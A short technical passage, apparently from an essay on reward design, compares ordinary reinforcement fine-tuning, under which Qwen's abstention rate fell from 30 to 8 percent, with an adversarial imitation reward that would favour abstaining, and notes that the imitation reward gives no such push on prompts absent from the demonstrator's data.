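They differ before that point. The reward in ordinary reinforcement fine-tuning doesn't depend on how often anyone else abstains, so nothing opposed Qwen's fall from 30 to 8 percent. Suppose an adversarial imitator had fallen to 8 percent while its demonstrator abstained 30 percent of the time. Under Ma and colleagues' formula, abstaining would earn log(0.30/0.08), or 1.32, and answering would earn log(0.70/0.92), or −0.27. Abstaining would earn 1.6 more than answering, and about half of all groups of eight responses would include an abstention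 to reinforce. A fall like Qwen's is therefore weak evidence that an adversarial imitator would lose its abstentions too.

The opposing reward exists only for prompts in the training data. If the demonstrator's recorded prompts include no unanswerable questions, the discriminator never compares the two models on one, and an adversarial imitator could learn to answer everything, as Qwen did. The abstention would then disappear because the data contained no examples of it.
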